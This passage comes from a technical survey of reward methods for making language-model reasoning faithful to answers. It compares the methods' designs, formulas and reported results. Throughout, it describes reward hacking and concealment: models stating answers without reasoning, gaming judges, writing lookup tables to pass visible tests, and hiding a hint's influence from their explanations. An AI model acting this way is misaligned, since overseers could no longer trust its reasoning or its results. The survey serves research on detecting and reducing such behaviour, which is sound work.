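ACRE works on multiple-choice questions. After the policy has answered, the training code shuffles the options and prompts for a new answer, keeping the trace and the image or video the same. A trace that ends with "the answer is (C)" may now point to the wrong option, but one that describes what the right option says still identifies it.

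ACRE adds a consistency reward to the ordinary reward. The totals below use a reward of 1 for a correct first answer and exclude bonuses for format and length.

| First answer | Answer after the shuffle | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | The same wrong option | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wrong | A different wrong option | 0 | 0 |

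Failing the shuffle lowers the reward for a right answer by only 0.1, but this penalty has the most influence on questions the policy already gets right, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight rollouts get the first answer right and half of them fail the shuffle, those that pass get an advantage of +1 and those that fail get −1. If instead three rollouts pass, three fail and two receive no reward, the advantages are +0.64, +0.52 and −1.73, so the update reinforces the traces that failed almost as strongly as those that passed.

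Huang and colleagues chose the values 0.9 and 0.3 because they gave the highest accuracy on MMVU, which they also used to evaluate the finished model. With plain GRPO, 49.8% of MMVU answers stayed the same after a shuffle, compared with 74.6% with ACRE. On two other video benchmarks, the share rose only from 10.4% to 17.3% and from 25.6% to 29.6%, so most answers still changed. Average accuracy on video questions rose from 61.5% to 63.7%, and training took 24% more GPU time.

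Shuffling the answer options stops a trace from passing by giving only the correct letter, but a trace that includes the answer's text, such as "the answer is the red car", will pass every time, even with no supporting reasoning.

GRPO-CARE measures a probability instead of asking for a second answer. It uses a reference model, which starts as a copy of the policy and moves a small step towards it every ten updates. For each correct rollout, the reference model reads the question, the video and the trace $\tau$, and the code averages the probabilities it gives to the tokens of the policy's answer $a$:

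$$p = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i \mid x, \tau, a_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is the question and video. The code caps $p$ at 0.95 and gives a bonus of 0.5 to each correct rollout whose capped value is no more than 0.01 below the average capped value of the correct rollouts. If four correct rollouts have values of 0.99, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.60, the capped values average 0.85 and the threshold is 0.84, so the first three earn the bonus.

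Restricting the bonus to correct answers avoids rewarding traces that lead consistently to a wrong one. The cap removes any benefit from pushing the probability beyond 0.95. Because the reference model changes slowly, it should also be harder for the policy to raise its reward with a signal that only the latest version of the policy can decode. But a trace can still simply state the answer. The reference model also receives the video, so it may assign a high probability to an easy answer regardless of the trace.

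Chen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge whether the reasoning supported the answer. The share of responses where it did was 57.9% with standard GRPO and 82.4% with GRPO-CARE, while accuracy on the hardest set of questions rose from 46.7% to 53.4%. However, GRPO-CARE also drops GRPO's penalty on drift from the starting model. Dropping the penalty without adding any bonus raised consistency to 70.0% and accuracy to 51.3%, which is about half of the gain in consistency and two thirds of the gain in accuracy.

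Chen and colleagues also tried a more literal version, in which the reference model wrote its own answer from the trace and the bonus depended on whether that answer was correct. This gave the most consistent traces of any variant, at 86.4%, but an accuracy of 49.4%, lower than with no bonus. They attribute the low accuracy to the randomness of sampling a new answer.

If the reader scores whichever answer the policy gave, a confident mistake can score well because the trace and the answer agree. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) avoids this differently from GRPO-CARE, in a task where the model predicts a box around a target. The training code replaces the model's answer with the annotated one and rewards the trace for making the annotated answer likely. This reward measures whether the trace supports the right answer, but not whether the model followed its own trace. The method therefore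 adds another term for cases where the trace supports the right box, with a bonus if the predicted box overlaps it enough and a penalty if the prediction misses.

### Reading only the stated reasons

The reader can be much simpler if the answer is yes or no. In *OS-Oracle*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for AI agents that operate phones and computers. Given a proposed action, such as a click, the critic writes its reasoning and then judges whether the action is correct. During ordinary GRPO training, it sometimes argued for an action and then rejected it.

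Their version, CP-GRPO, infers a verdict from the critic's reasons alone. A program counts words and phrases from a positive list ("relevant", "valid") and a negative list ("incorrect", "error"), and the list with more matches determines the verdict. If the counts are equal, another model, Qwen3-8B, reads the reasons and chooses yes or no. The critic earns a consistency reward if its own verdict matches the inferred one, but this makes up only 5% of the maximum total reward.

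On a benchmark of 738 actions, consistency rose from 90.5% to 99.6%, as mismatches fell from 70 to 3. Accuracy fell from 66.1% to 65.3%, a difference of six actions. But Wu and colleagues measured consistency with the same rule they used as the reward. A critic could reach 99.6% by making its reasons match its verdict, or just by choosing words from the appropriate list. "The click is valid and relevant, but it will delete the user's files" counts as two points in favor of the click. The rule doesn't use the screenshot, so it also can't check whether the reasons are true.

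### Answers grounded in documents

When the goal is faithfulness to a source, the source is the obvious information to withhold. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this in CANOE, the method described in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4o write a passage and a question for each of 10,000 training examples. Every question has a known short answer, so a program can check the result.

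The policy reads the passage, reasons, writes a long answer in full sentences and then gives a short answer of a few words. For a question about where Super Mario comes from, the long answer might be "Super Mario originated from Japan" and the short answer "Japan". The reward is the sum of three scores, each 0 or 1:

$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{proxy}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

The accuracy score is 1 if the short answer exactly matches the known answer. The format score is 1 if the output has the required parts. For the proxy score, the training code replaces the original passage with the long answer and asks the model the question again. The proxy score is 1 if the model now gives the correct short answer.

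A good long answer should contain the short answer, so stating it is not a loophole here. But when asked where Super Mario comes from, the model may answer "Japan" from memory even if the long answer contains nothing useful. Si and colleagues therefore include passages that contradict common knowledge. If a passage states that Super Mario comes from Brazil, the correct answer for training purposes is "Brazil", which the model is unlikely to produce from memory. Replacing these passages with factual ones lowered the trained model's average score on a separate test of source faithfulness from 74.6% to 69.7%.

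Unsupported additions are a bigger problem. If the passage gives only Super Mario's country of origin and the long answer adds a release date, the second query will still produce the correct country, so the long answer gets the full reward.

The separate test does catch such additions. It uses MiniCheck, a model trained to recognise whether a text supports a statement, and counts a response as unfaithful if it contains any unsupported statement. The share of faithful responses from Llama-3-8B rose from 64.2% to 74.4% on news summaries, from 77.1% to 84.4% on simplified text and from 58.5% to 64.9% on long answers to questions. Because MiniCheck played no part in the reward, these gains are better evidence than a rise in the proxy score would be.

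It is still unclear how much of the improvement comes from the proxy score, because the relevant comparison removed both that score and the requirement to write a long answer. Without them, the model often copied pieces of the passage instead of doing the task, and its writing quality rating fell from 79.7 to 23.5. Si and colleagues did not report a faithfulness score for this model, because copied text can pass a test of whether the passage supports it and still be useless as an answer.

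A search agent needs more checks because it repeatedly thinks, sends a query, reads the results and thinks again before it answers. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) check whether the agent's thinking justifies its query, whether its next thoughts reflect what it retrieved, and whether its last thoughts support its answer.

The existing agent Search-R1 shows why a correct answer alone is not enough. Adding a reward for correct formatting left its average accuracy almost unchanged, at 43.6% compared with 43.1%, but the share of answers that appeared anywhere in the preceding thoughts fell from 80.8% to 15.0%. In one case, the agent wrote in its last thoughts only that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, and then correctly answered "Wilhelm Röntgen".

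The training method, VERITAS, rewards two of the links:

- For the link between retrieved text and thoughts, a judge model decides whether the thoughts rest on the text, and marks down reasoning that ignores it, contradicts it or adds unsupported claims.
- For the link between thoughts and answer, a program checks whether the answer appears word for word in the last block of thinking.

Xu and colleagues left out the link between thoughts and queries because existing agents already did well on it. Both rewards have small weights compared with the reward for a correct answer.

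The word-for-word check accepts any block of thinking that names the answer, so it doesn't close the loophole on its own. The check on retrieved text is harder to satisfy because the search results must also support the answer. It also helped more. Rewarding only this check raised the share of answers found in the last thoughts to 86.9%, about the same as the 86.5% from rewarding that property directly.

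With this reward, the average score for using retrieved text rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The same judge, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, supplied both the reward and the final faithfulness scores. It agreed with one of the researchers on 91 of 100 examples. The researchers also used a newer Claude model to assess agents from before this training, but that doesn't show whether the trained agent had learned to get high scores from the judge without becoming more faithful.

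One comparison suggests this concern is real. When training used the faithfulness reward from the start, the judge's faithfulness score reached 76.6%, but accuracy was only 43.3%. Xu and colleagues call this reward hacking. To address it, they start by rewarding only correct answers and phase in the faithfulness reward after the first pass through the data. The delay improved accuracy and lowered the faithfulness score by 6.9 points. Without an independent judge, we can't know whether the 6.9 points lost had reflected better use of evidence.

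### Free-text explanations

An explanation can also fail, less obviously, by supporting the opposite conclusion equally well. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, asked GPT-4 to explain why a hotel review was genuine, then why it was fake. Both explanations cited the review's very positive language. Each sounds plausible, but the shared evidence does not explain why a model would choose one verdict over the other.

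Their measure, PEX, asks how much an explanation changes the odds of the model's prediction. Let $q$ be the question, including the review, $a$ the prediction, $\neg a$ the opposite prediction and $e$ the explanation. The score is

$$C(e) = \log\frac{M(a \mid q,e)}{M(\neg a \mid q,e)} - \log\frac{M(a \mid q)}{M(\neg a \mid q)}$$

where $M$ gives the model's probabilities. This is a weight of evidence, a standard way to express how strongly a piece of evidence favors one hypothesis over another. The model sees the review both times, and the subtraction removes the confidence it had before it read the explanation. GRPO-CARE has no such correction.

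Suppose the model thinks a review is 80% likely to be fake. The odds are 4 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 1.39. If an explanation raises the probability to 97%, the log odds rise to 3.48, and the explanation's score is the change, 2.09. If the explanation lowers the probability to 60%, the log odds fall to 0.41 and the score is −0.98. Zhao and Daumé count scores above 2 as consistent and scores below 0 as inconsistent.

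Most explanations scored below 0, meaning they made the model less confident in the prediction they were supposed to justify. On reviews of hotels and Amazon products, about 62% of explanations from Yi-1.5 scored below 0, compared with 75% from Llama-2 and 86% from Mistral.

To improve the scores, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely. They sampled 80 explanations for each review, ranked them by PEX and paired some of the best with some of the worst. Average scores rose by between 1.8 and 6.6 points. The percentage gains ranged from 43.1% to 292.3%, but these are hard to interpret because the score can be negative or close to zero. Mistral's average on hotel reviews stayed below zero after training, since even the best explanations it had sampled were inconsistent.

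PEX has the same loophole. "This review is fake because it is clearly not genuine" could raise the model's confidence and score well while explaining nothing. This is hard to fix because a sound explanation should also make the answer more predictable. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) trains a model to rewrite questions so that another model can solve them more easily. To keep the rewriter from including the answer, it penalizes rewrites that make the answer too much more predictable. That works because a question should not reveal its answer, but the same penalty on explanations would punish good ones along with empty ones.

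Zhao and Daumé recognised that more consistent explanations might not be more faithful, so they tested faithfulness separately. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. The observer was a second language model, the student, which learned from 10 or 20 reviews with the first model's verdicts and explanations. The student then predicted the first model's verdicts on new reviews without seeing the explanations, which could have revealed the verdicts.

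Students did better in all six combinations of model and dataset when they learned from explanations generated after preference training rather than before it. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 1.5 to 9.7 points higher. The largest gain was for Yi-1.5 on Amazon reviews, from 75.5 to 85.2.

This is a much better test than checking PEX again, but the first model was itself good at spotting fake reviews, with F1 scores of 93% and 94%. Any accurate description of the features of fake reviews would therefore help a student predict its verdicts, even if the model had not relied on those features. The result shows that the explanations became more informative, but only suggests that they became more faithful.

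### When consistency and robustness conflict

A trace can agree with its answer even if the model didn't need the trace to reach it. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, studied five trained models that answer questions about images. They made the models skip their reasoning by inserting a short, uninformative thinking block. The models became less certain of their answers, so the reasoning had some effect, but accuracy rose in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark and never fell by more than 2.3 points.

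The researchers then trained a model with GRPO. During training, its accuracy on the benchmarks rose, but its reasoning increasingly disagreed with its final answers. They call this a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness, though by "faithfulness" they mean only that the reasoning agrees with the answer. Their labels for agreement seem reliable, since three judge models all gave the same verdict in 89% to 94% of cases.

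Zhao and colleagues tried two remedies. Training on examples that included correct or misleading captions, or that started the model's reasoning with a correct or false statement, made the model more robust to misleading captions but did not stop its reasoning from drifting away from its answers. Rewarding agreement between the reasoning and the answers did restore that agreement. Combining the two remedies, however, brought little gain in robustness and made training unstable, and the model could collapse onto shortcuts.

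The tests with false statements suggest why the two goals can conflict. If a model's reasoning begins with a false claim about an image, the model can ignore the claim and still answer correctly, which is robust but inconsistent. It can also follow the claim to a wrong answer, which is consistent but not robust. The models that best resisted misleading text tended to have the least consistent reasoning. The best response is to correct the claim in writing and then answer correctly, which requires the model to look at the image again. A reward for agreement does not require this, because a trace that only states the final answer agrees with it just as well.

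## Rewarding explanations that pass causal tests

An explanation can agree with an answer without having anything to do with how the model reached it. A causal test checks for a connection by changing something, such as a word in the prompt or part of the reasoning, and running the model again. If the answer changes, the altered part mattered, and a faithful explanation should reflect that. Several research groups have turned such tests into training rewards.

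### Matching influence with mention

The most direct version comes from Cheah and colleagues, whose example of Jordan "secretly" staying late shows the idea. Each training example goes through four steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as whether one sentence follows from another.
2. A program inserts something into the question, and the model answers again. The influence $I$ is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it stays the same.
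3. The model explains its second answer. The mention $M$ is 1 if a program finds the inserted word, or another form of it, in the explanation.
4. The explanation earns a reward of 1 if $M = I$, and 0 otherwise.

The model should therefore cite an insertion that changed its answer and leave out one that didn't. GRPO compares 16 explanations of the same answer and computes the update from only the explanations' tokens.

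Cheah and colleagues used two kinds of insertion. One was a single neutral word, such as "smilingly" or "robustly", which a program placed where the grammar allowed. The other was an opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", which always favored a wrong answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about logical inference and social situations, then tested them on new questions of the same types and on two unfamiliar datasets.

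Their measure of success is Phi-CCT, the correlation between influence and mention across a whole dataset. Let $n_{IM}$ be the number of examples with each combination, so that $n_{10}$ counts the insertions that changed the answer but went unmentioned. Then

$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00} - n_{10}\,n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}$$

A model that cites exactly the insertions that mattered scores 1, and one whose mentions are unrelated to influence scores 0.

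| Model | Insertion | Familiar datasets, before → after | Unfamiliar datasets, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Word | 0.048 → 0.536 | −0.073 → 0.070 |
| Qwen3-8B | Word | 0.210 → 0.404 | 0.069 → 0.093 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinion | 0.038 → 0.664 | 0.012 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opinion | 0.058 → 0.607 | 0.048 → 0.691 |

The gains are large on familiar datasets but generally smaller on unfamiliar ones, where the 0.691 is an exception. The ability to cite influential words hardly carried over to unfamiliar datasets. Transfer between the two kinds of insertion was also weak. Cheah and colleagues highlight a score of 0.178 for Llama, which they describe as trained on words and tested on opinions, but their results table lists it as trained on opinions and tested on words.

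The opinions may have been easier because they always favor a wrong answer, so a model can guess whether an opinion swayed it by checking whether its answer matches the suggestion. A rule like "mention the colleague if I agree with the colleague" would earn most of the reward, and anyone reading the prompt and answer could apply it. No such rule exists for "smilingly", which might explain why those results are lower and transfer less well.

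A model that can detect what influenced its answer may still not disclose it. The researchers also fine-tuned models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models improved at this, but when asked to explain an answer, they still often wrote that the word had not affected it.

Cheah and colleagues checked for two ways of gaming the reward. A model could copy large parts of the prompt to be sure of including the inserted word, but the overlap between prompts and explanations that correctly mentioned the word did not rise significantly. A model could also write less to avoid mentioning the word by accident. Explanations did get shorter, especially when they left the word out, which the researchers call a risk-averse strategy.

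Neither check covers explanations that include the word without acknowledging that it affected the answer. In one of their examples, a colleague's suggestion changes Qwen's answer to C. The trained model gives other reasons for C and then adds, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This explanation earns the full reward, although a reader would think the model had reached C independently and then noticed that the colleague agreed.

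### When the reward and the metric part ways

The reward scores one explanation at a time, while Phi-CCT is computed over the whole dataset, so the two can rank models differently. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 insertions change the answer. A model that never mentions an insertion is right about the other 900, so it earns an average reward of 0.9 without showing any ability to tell which insertions mattered. Its Phi-CCT is undefined because its mentions never vary, but by convention it counts as 0.

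Now take a model that mentions 80 of the 100 influential insertions and, by mistake, 120 of the 900 others. It is right in 80 + 780 cases, for an average reward of 0.86. Its Phi-CCT is

$$\phi = \frac{80 \times 780 - 20 \times 120}{\sqrt{100 \times 900 \times 200 \times 800}} = \frac{60{,}000}{120{,}000} = 0.5$$

The more informative model therefore earns less, and training would favor silence unless the model could learn to make far fewer false mentions.

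Cheah and colleagues avoid this by balancing the data so that half of the insertions in each dataset are influential. A model that never mentions the insertions then receives only 0.5, while the second model receives about 0.83. But balancing also raises Phi-CCT, even when the rates of correct and false mentions stay the same. The second model scores 0.67 on balanced data, close to the best score on the familiar datasets. It scores 0.5 on the original mix, where one insertion in ten is influential and only 80 of the 200 insertions it cites had any effect. A balanced test can therefore make a model's disclosures look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

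### Predicting what the model would have done

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) presents CST, a method that rewards a model's reasoning when it lets a second model, the simulator, predict how the first would answer a changed question. This is more demanding than checking for a particular word, since any sentence containing the word would pass that check.

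In most of their experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and the changed question leaves it out. The simulator sees the original question, the model's reasoning and answer, and the changed question. The reasoning counts as faithful if the simulator then predicts the model's actual answer to the changed question:

$$F = \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_o, r_o, y_o, x_c) = y_c\big]$$

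Here $g$ is the simulator, $x_o$, $r_o$ and $y_o$ are the original question, reasoning and answer, and $x_c$ and $y_c$ are the changed question and the model's answer to it. A second prediction, made without the reasoning, shows how much the reasoning helped.

In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong for a woman to eat a donut her husband was saving for breakfast, and added that they thought it wasn't. The model (gpt-oss-120b) answered no, but it answered yes when the user's opinion was left out. Before training, its reasoning argued that taking the donut was only minor rudeness, which would lead a simulator to predict "no" with or without the opinion. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and then, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", so a simulator can now predict the "yes". The model still changes its answer to match the user's opinion.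 Hase and Potts accept this because they want the model to report what influences its answers, rather than to choose better influences.

When the reasoning fails the test, CST has an untrained copy of the model rewrite it to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly. This way, CST doesn't depend on the model making such admissions by chance. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely. CST took two hours to reach a level that reinforcement learning on the same reward, without rewriting, took more than ten hours to reach. It also did better on cues absent from training (81% against about 67%). The average length of the reasoning rose from 137 to 187 words with reinforcement learning but was 133 with CST.

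Those percentages are G-means, the geometric mean of two rates: how often the simulator correctly identifies cues that changed the answer, and how often it correctly identifies cues that did not. A model that never mentions cues would score badly even if influential cues were rare, because the first rate would be close to zero. Across four datasets, CST raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points. On SNLI, a test of logical inference, the simulator identified 12% of influential cues before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%.

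These are the strongest results for any reward in this group, but they depend heavily on the kind of change:

- **Cues against an answer.** Some cues argued against an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. Training on these fitted the training examples perfectly but raised the G-mean on test questions only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an option.
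- **General changes to the question.** When another model varied the question freely, for instance by asking about "least" instead of "most", the simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On MMLU, it didn't rise at all.
- **Cues the model hasn't seen.** When the cue appeared only in the changed question, the model had to guess which cue to discuss. It often described its response to one cue when the test used another.

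The last result suggests that the general changes were so hard because a model can report the effect of something in its input but can't cover every change someone might make to the question.

### Changing the decision instead of the explanation

If a model is rewarded when its explanations mention what influenced its decisions and leave out what didn't, it can earn the reward by describing its decisions more accurately or by making decisions that are easier to describe. For example, influence and mention would always match if the model ignored every insertion and never mentioned any, or if it followed every suggestion and always said so. Ignoring irrelevant opinions would be an improvement, but following every suggestion would be a bad habit even if the model always disclosed it.

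Cheah and colleagues largely remove this incentive during training. They label each insertion by whether it changed the original model's answer and never update those labels, so a change in the model's decisions can't change the reward. But explanations and decisions come from the same weights, so training on explanations may still shift decisions, and the researchers did not measure whether it did.

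This makes their scores harder to interpret. In one passage they say the evaluation used the trained model's current decisions. If so, part of the gain may come from those decisions drifting towards the old labels, as they acknowledge. Elsewhere they say it used the original model's decisions, in which case the scores would measure how well the trained model explains the original model's choices. They propose updating the labels throughout training, which would fix the mismatch but would also let the model gain by changing its decisions.

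Hase and Potts provide evidence that this can happen. On two of the four datasets with general changes, the simulator got better even when it couldn't see the reasoning. The model's answers had become more predictable, and the explanations had contributed little to the gain.

CST gives extra weight to reasoning that corrects a wrong prediction by the simulator. These corrections usually occur when a cue influenced the answer, because the simulator seldom guesses this influence by itself. The extra weight therefore reinforces both following the cue and admitting its influence. With a weight of 5, large models followed cues about as often as before. Hase and Potts warn that a higher weight can make the model more susceptible to cues, and note that a lower one can sometimes make it both less susceptible and easier to monitor.

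### Telling the reward model what the answer depended on

Sometimes the designer wants to change the decision. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. In a second task, BiasQA, the model had to choose "his" or "her" for a sentence about someone's profession without relying on stereotypes.

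The researchers used an off-the-shelf reward model, which scores responses as a human judge might. It gave high scores to correct answers and lower ones to responses that acknowledged breaking the rule. It scored only the text, so it couldn't detect unacknowledged violations. When the researchers sampled 16 responses and kept the one with the highest reward, accuracy on the algebra problems rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the solution fell from 2.7% to 1.7%.

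To give the reward model the missing information, they replace the forbidden material, swapping the solution for an unrelated one or the profession for "person", and run the model again. In the broad version, if the answer changes, the code adds a confession to the response before the reward model scores it. For the algebra task, the confession reads "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK." The narrow version adds it only if the first answer was correct (or stereotypical) and the second was not. This excludes some random changes but requires the designer to know which answer the forbidden material favors.

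They then used the rewards to build preference pairs and trained the model with DPO. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful responses, in which the model got the correct or stereotypical answer only with the forbidden material and didn't acknowledge it. These figures are for the larger of two reward models.

| Reward used in training | Math book, single answer | Math book, majority of 16 | BiasQA, single answer | BiasQA, majority of 16 |
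|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| Text only | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Broad confession | 28.3 | 35.2 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Narrow confession | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Training on the text alone made the model less faithful on both tasks. With the confessions, the model became more faithful on BiasQA than it was before training. The confessions helped little on the algebra problems, where the majority answers stayed less faithful than before training. Across both reward models, the confessions did better than the text-only reward in 14 of 16 comparisons.

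The code adds the confession even if the response already contains one, so the penalty is much the same whether or not the response admits to using forbidden material. The surest way for the model to avoid the penalty is to stop using that material, which is a sensible goal when the material is off limits. A fall in unfaithful responses may therefore come from fewer violations as well as from more open admission of them. The method also works only if the designer knows in advance what to remove.

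### Comparing the words behind an answer and its explanation

Attribution methods estimate how much every word in the prompt contributed to an output, so nobody has to choose in advance which words to test. LIME, one such method, hides different sets of words hundreds of times and fits a simple model to the changes in the output's probability. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, apply this method twice, once to the model's answer and once to its explanation. They call the explanation self-consistent if the same words were important for both.

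Their score is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the prompt's $m$ words. If $d_i$ is the difference between word $i$'s two ranks, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

If five words rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for the answer and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for the explanation, the squared differences sum to 4 and the score is $1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Real scores are much lower. In one question about sailing, "sails" and "windy" were important for the answer. The model's best explanation, which correctly reasoned that wind fills the sails, scored 0.25, and its worst, which shifted to calm seas, scored 0.08.

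Admoni and colleagues built the Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank, a dataset of more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models, with five explanations per answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on one set of commonsense questions, the average Spearman score was 0.05 for the worst of the five and 0.32 for the best. Cosine similarity, which also compares the sizes of the contributions, barely separated them (0.077 and 0.087). The researchers therefore used Spearman scores to choose the best and worst explanations, then trained on these pairs with DPO. This improved consistency without reducing accuracy, including on other question sets. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data brought much smaller gains.

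Scores for correct and incorrect answers differed by no more than about 0.01, which counts in the measure's favor because an explanation of a wrong answer can also be faithful. PEX, the log-odds measure from Zhao and Daumé, instead tests whether the explanation makes the answer more likely.

A more serious problem is that the gains did not transfer between attribution methods. A model that became more consistent according to LIME did not become more consistent according to a gradient-based method, or vice versa. The two methods also gave different average scores before training, 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with gradients for the same model and questions. If both measured what produced the answer, an improvement in one should show up in the other.

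An explanation can also misstate the role of the words that influenced it. Suppose a professor's hint changes a model's answer, and the model then writes, "I ignored the professor's hint." The hint influenced both the answer and that sentence, so comparing their attributions could give the false explanation a high score. The explanation would also pass a check for whether it mentions the hint, but a simulator that relied on it would make a wrong prediction, which would expose the error.

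### Depending on reasoning without depending on its content

Unlike the tests so far, which change the prompt, another approach changes the model's reasoning, assuming that a model that uses its reasoning should answer differently without it. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward based on this assumption and found no improvement in faithfulness.

Their model follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice about 13% of the time. The reward is

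$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + \lambda\,\text{dep}), \qquad \lambda = 0.3$$

where dep is 1 if the decision after the full reasoning differs from the decision after only part of it. A wrong decision earns 0, a correct one earns 1, and a correct one that depends on the complete reasoning earns 1.3. The bonus looks small, but when every rollout in a group is correct, GRPO magnifies the difference between those that earn it and those that don't, as it does with ACRE's small penalty for failing the shuffle.

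Cutting the reasoning short removes information, but it also disrupts the format in which the model normally makes decisions. Without any reasoning, Qwen3-8B speaks at 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent. A model that defaults to speaking whenever its reasoning is cut short will change many decisions, whatever the missing text said.

Mendi and Bent separated the two effects by replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Cutting the untrained model's reasoning in half changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with filler changed 40.3%. The remaining half therefore preserved some decisions that filler did not, and they used the difference of 12.6 percentage points to estimate how much the content mattered. Most of the raw effect came from disrupting the format. The reward includes no filler comparison, so a model can earn the bonus by relying on the presence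 of reasoning without relying more on its content.

The problem is worse because the model usually decides late. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the decision from the model's internal activations. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, these classifiers did little better than one given only the prompt. By the end, they were almost perfect. A cut at the halfway point therefore usually comes before the model has settled on a decision, so the decision can easily change.

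They repeated the training with three random seeds for each reward and measured the filler-controlled difference each time:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| With the dependence bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

All six results are below the untrained model's 0.126. The average is higher with the bonus, but the gap between the averages (about 0.06) is much smaller than the spread among the three runs without it (0.18). The bonus appeared to help a lot with seed 2 and to hurt with seed 3. These results are not good evidence of a benefit, though three runs can't rule out a small one.

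A weak training signal is another possible cause. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group whose rollouts all earn the same reward, and about 15 of every 16 groups were like this. More varied sampling, larger groups and longer training cut the share to about 3 in 16 but did not improve the quality of the decisions. Mendi and Bent do not report how these changes affected the model's dependence on its reasoning. A better reward would probably compare the partial reasoning with filler during training, as their audit does afterwards.

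### Changing the update and leaving the reward alone

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, train the model on its usual task reward but change how that reward alters the weights, so they don't need to design a faithfulness reward.

They picture two routes by which a prompt can affect an answer. Information can pass from the prompt into the reasoning and from there to the answer, or it can go straight from the prompt to the answer. Ordinary GRPO strengthens whichever route earns the reward. Jia and colleagues tried four ways of favoring the route through the reasoning:

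- **Update mask.** During the update, the answer's tokens can't attend to the prompt.
- **Gradient mask.** The answer can still attend to the prompt, but the update can't strengthen that connection.
- **CoT Gradient.** Only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- **FACT.** The training code disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in the most harmful direction, so that relying on it directly becomes less useful.

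The model writes its rollouts and receives its rewards in the normal way in all four cases.

The clearest experiment used a task that makes cheating easy. A model receives a faulty program with some visible tests and is rewarded when the program passes them. It can repair the program or write a lookup table that returns the expected result for each visible test. Gemma3-4B learned to cheat under every method. Its programs soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and lookup tables became more common.

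With ordinary GRPO, the model almost never drafted the lookup table in its reasoning, which instead contained generic remarks about empty inputs and edge cases. The gradient mask did no better. The table appeared in the reasoning much more often with the other three methods, most consistently with CoT Gradient. A separate judge model confirmed this pattern, which also held for the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma3.

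However, the reasoning does include the lookup table's code, without acknowledging that it is cheating. In a published example, the CoT Gradient model lists some cases the program doesn't handle, announces a corrected version and then writes out the table. A monitor that understands code would catch this, but it might be missed by one that relied on the accompanying prose.

In an arithmetic task, the prompt included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. With ordinary GRPO, Gemma3-1B learned to follow the guess and seldom mentioned it. All four changes made mentions much more common, and CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong. To check whether the mentions affected the answer, Jia and colleagues altered the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning and compared the effects. After ordinary training, altering the prompt had the larger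 effect. After CoT Gradient or either mask, altering the reasoning had at least about as much effect as altering the prompt. This suggests that these changes made the answer depend more on the content of the reasoning. The dependence bonus that Mendi and Bent tested did not reliably do this.

CoT Gradient also helped when wrong hints appeared only in testing. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary maths problems without these hints. The CoT Gradient model then followed the hints about as often as a model trained with standard GRPO. But when it did, its reasoning contained the hinted value about 90% of the time, while the standard model's reasoning contained it less often as training went on.

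These experiments use fairly small models and shortcuts that are easy to spot in text. The two masks also need so much computation that the researchers left them out of the 7-billion-parameter experiment. Still, the approach has a practical advantage over the rewards above because it gives the model no faithfulness score to exploit. It could be combined with such a reward, though Jia and colleagues did not test this.

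## Rewarding the model's assessment of its own output

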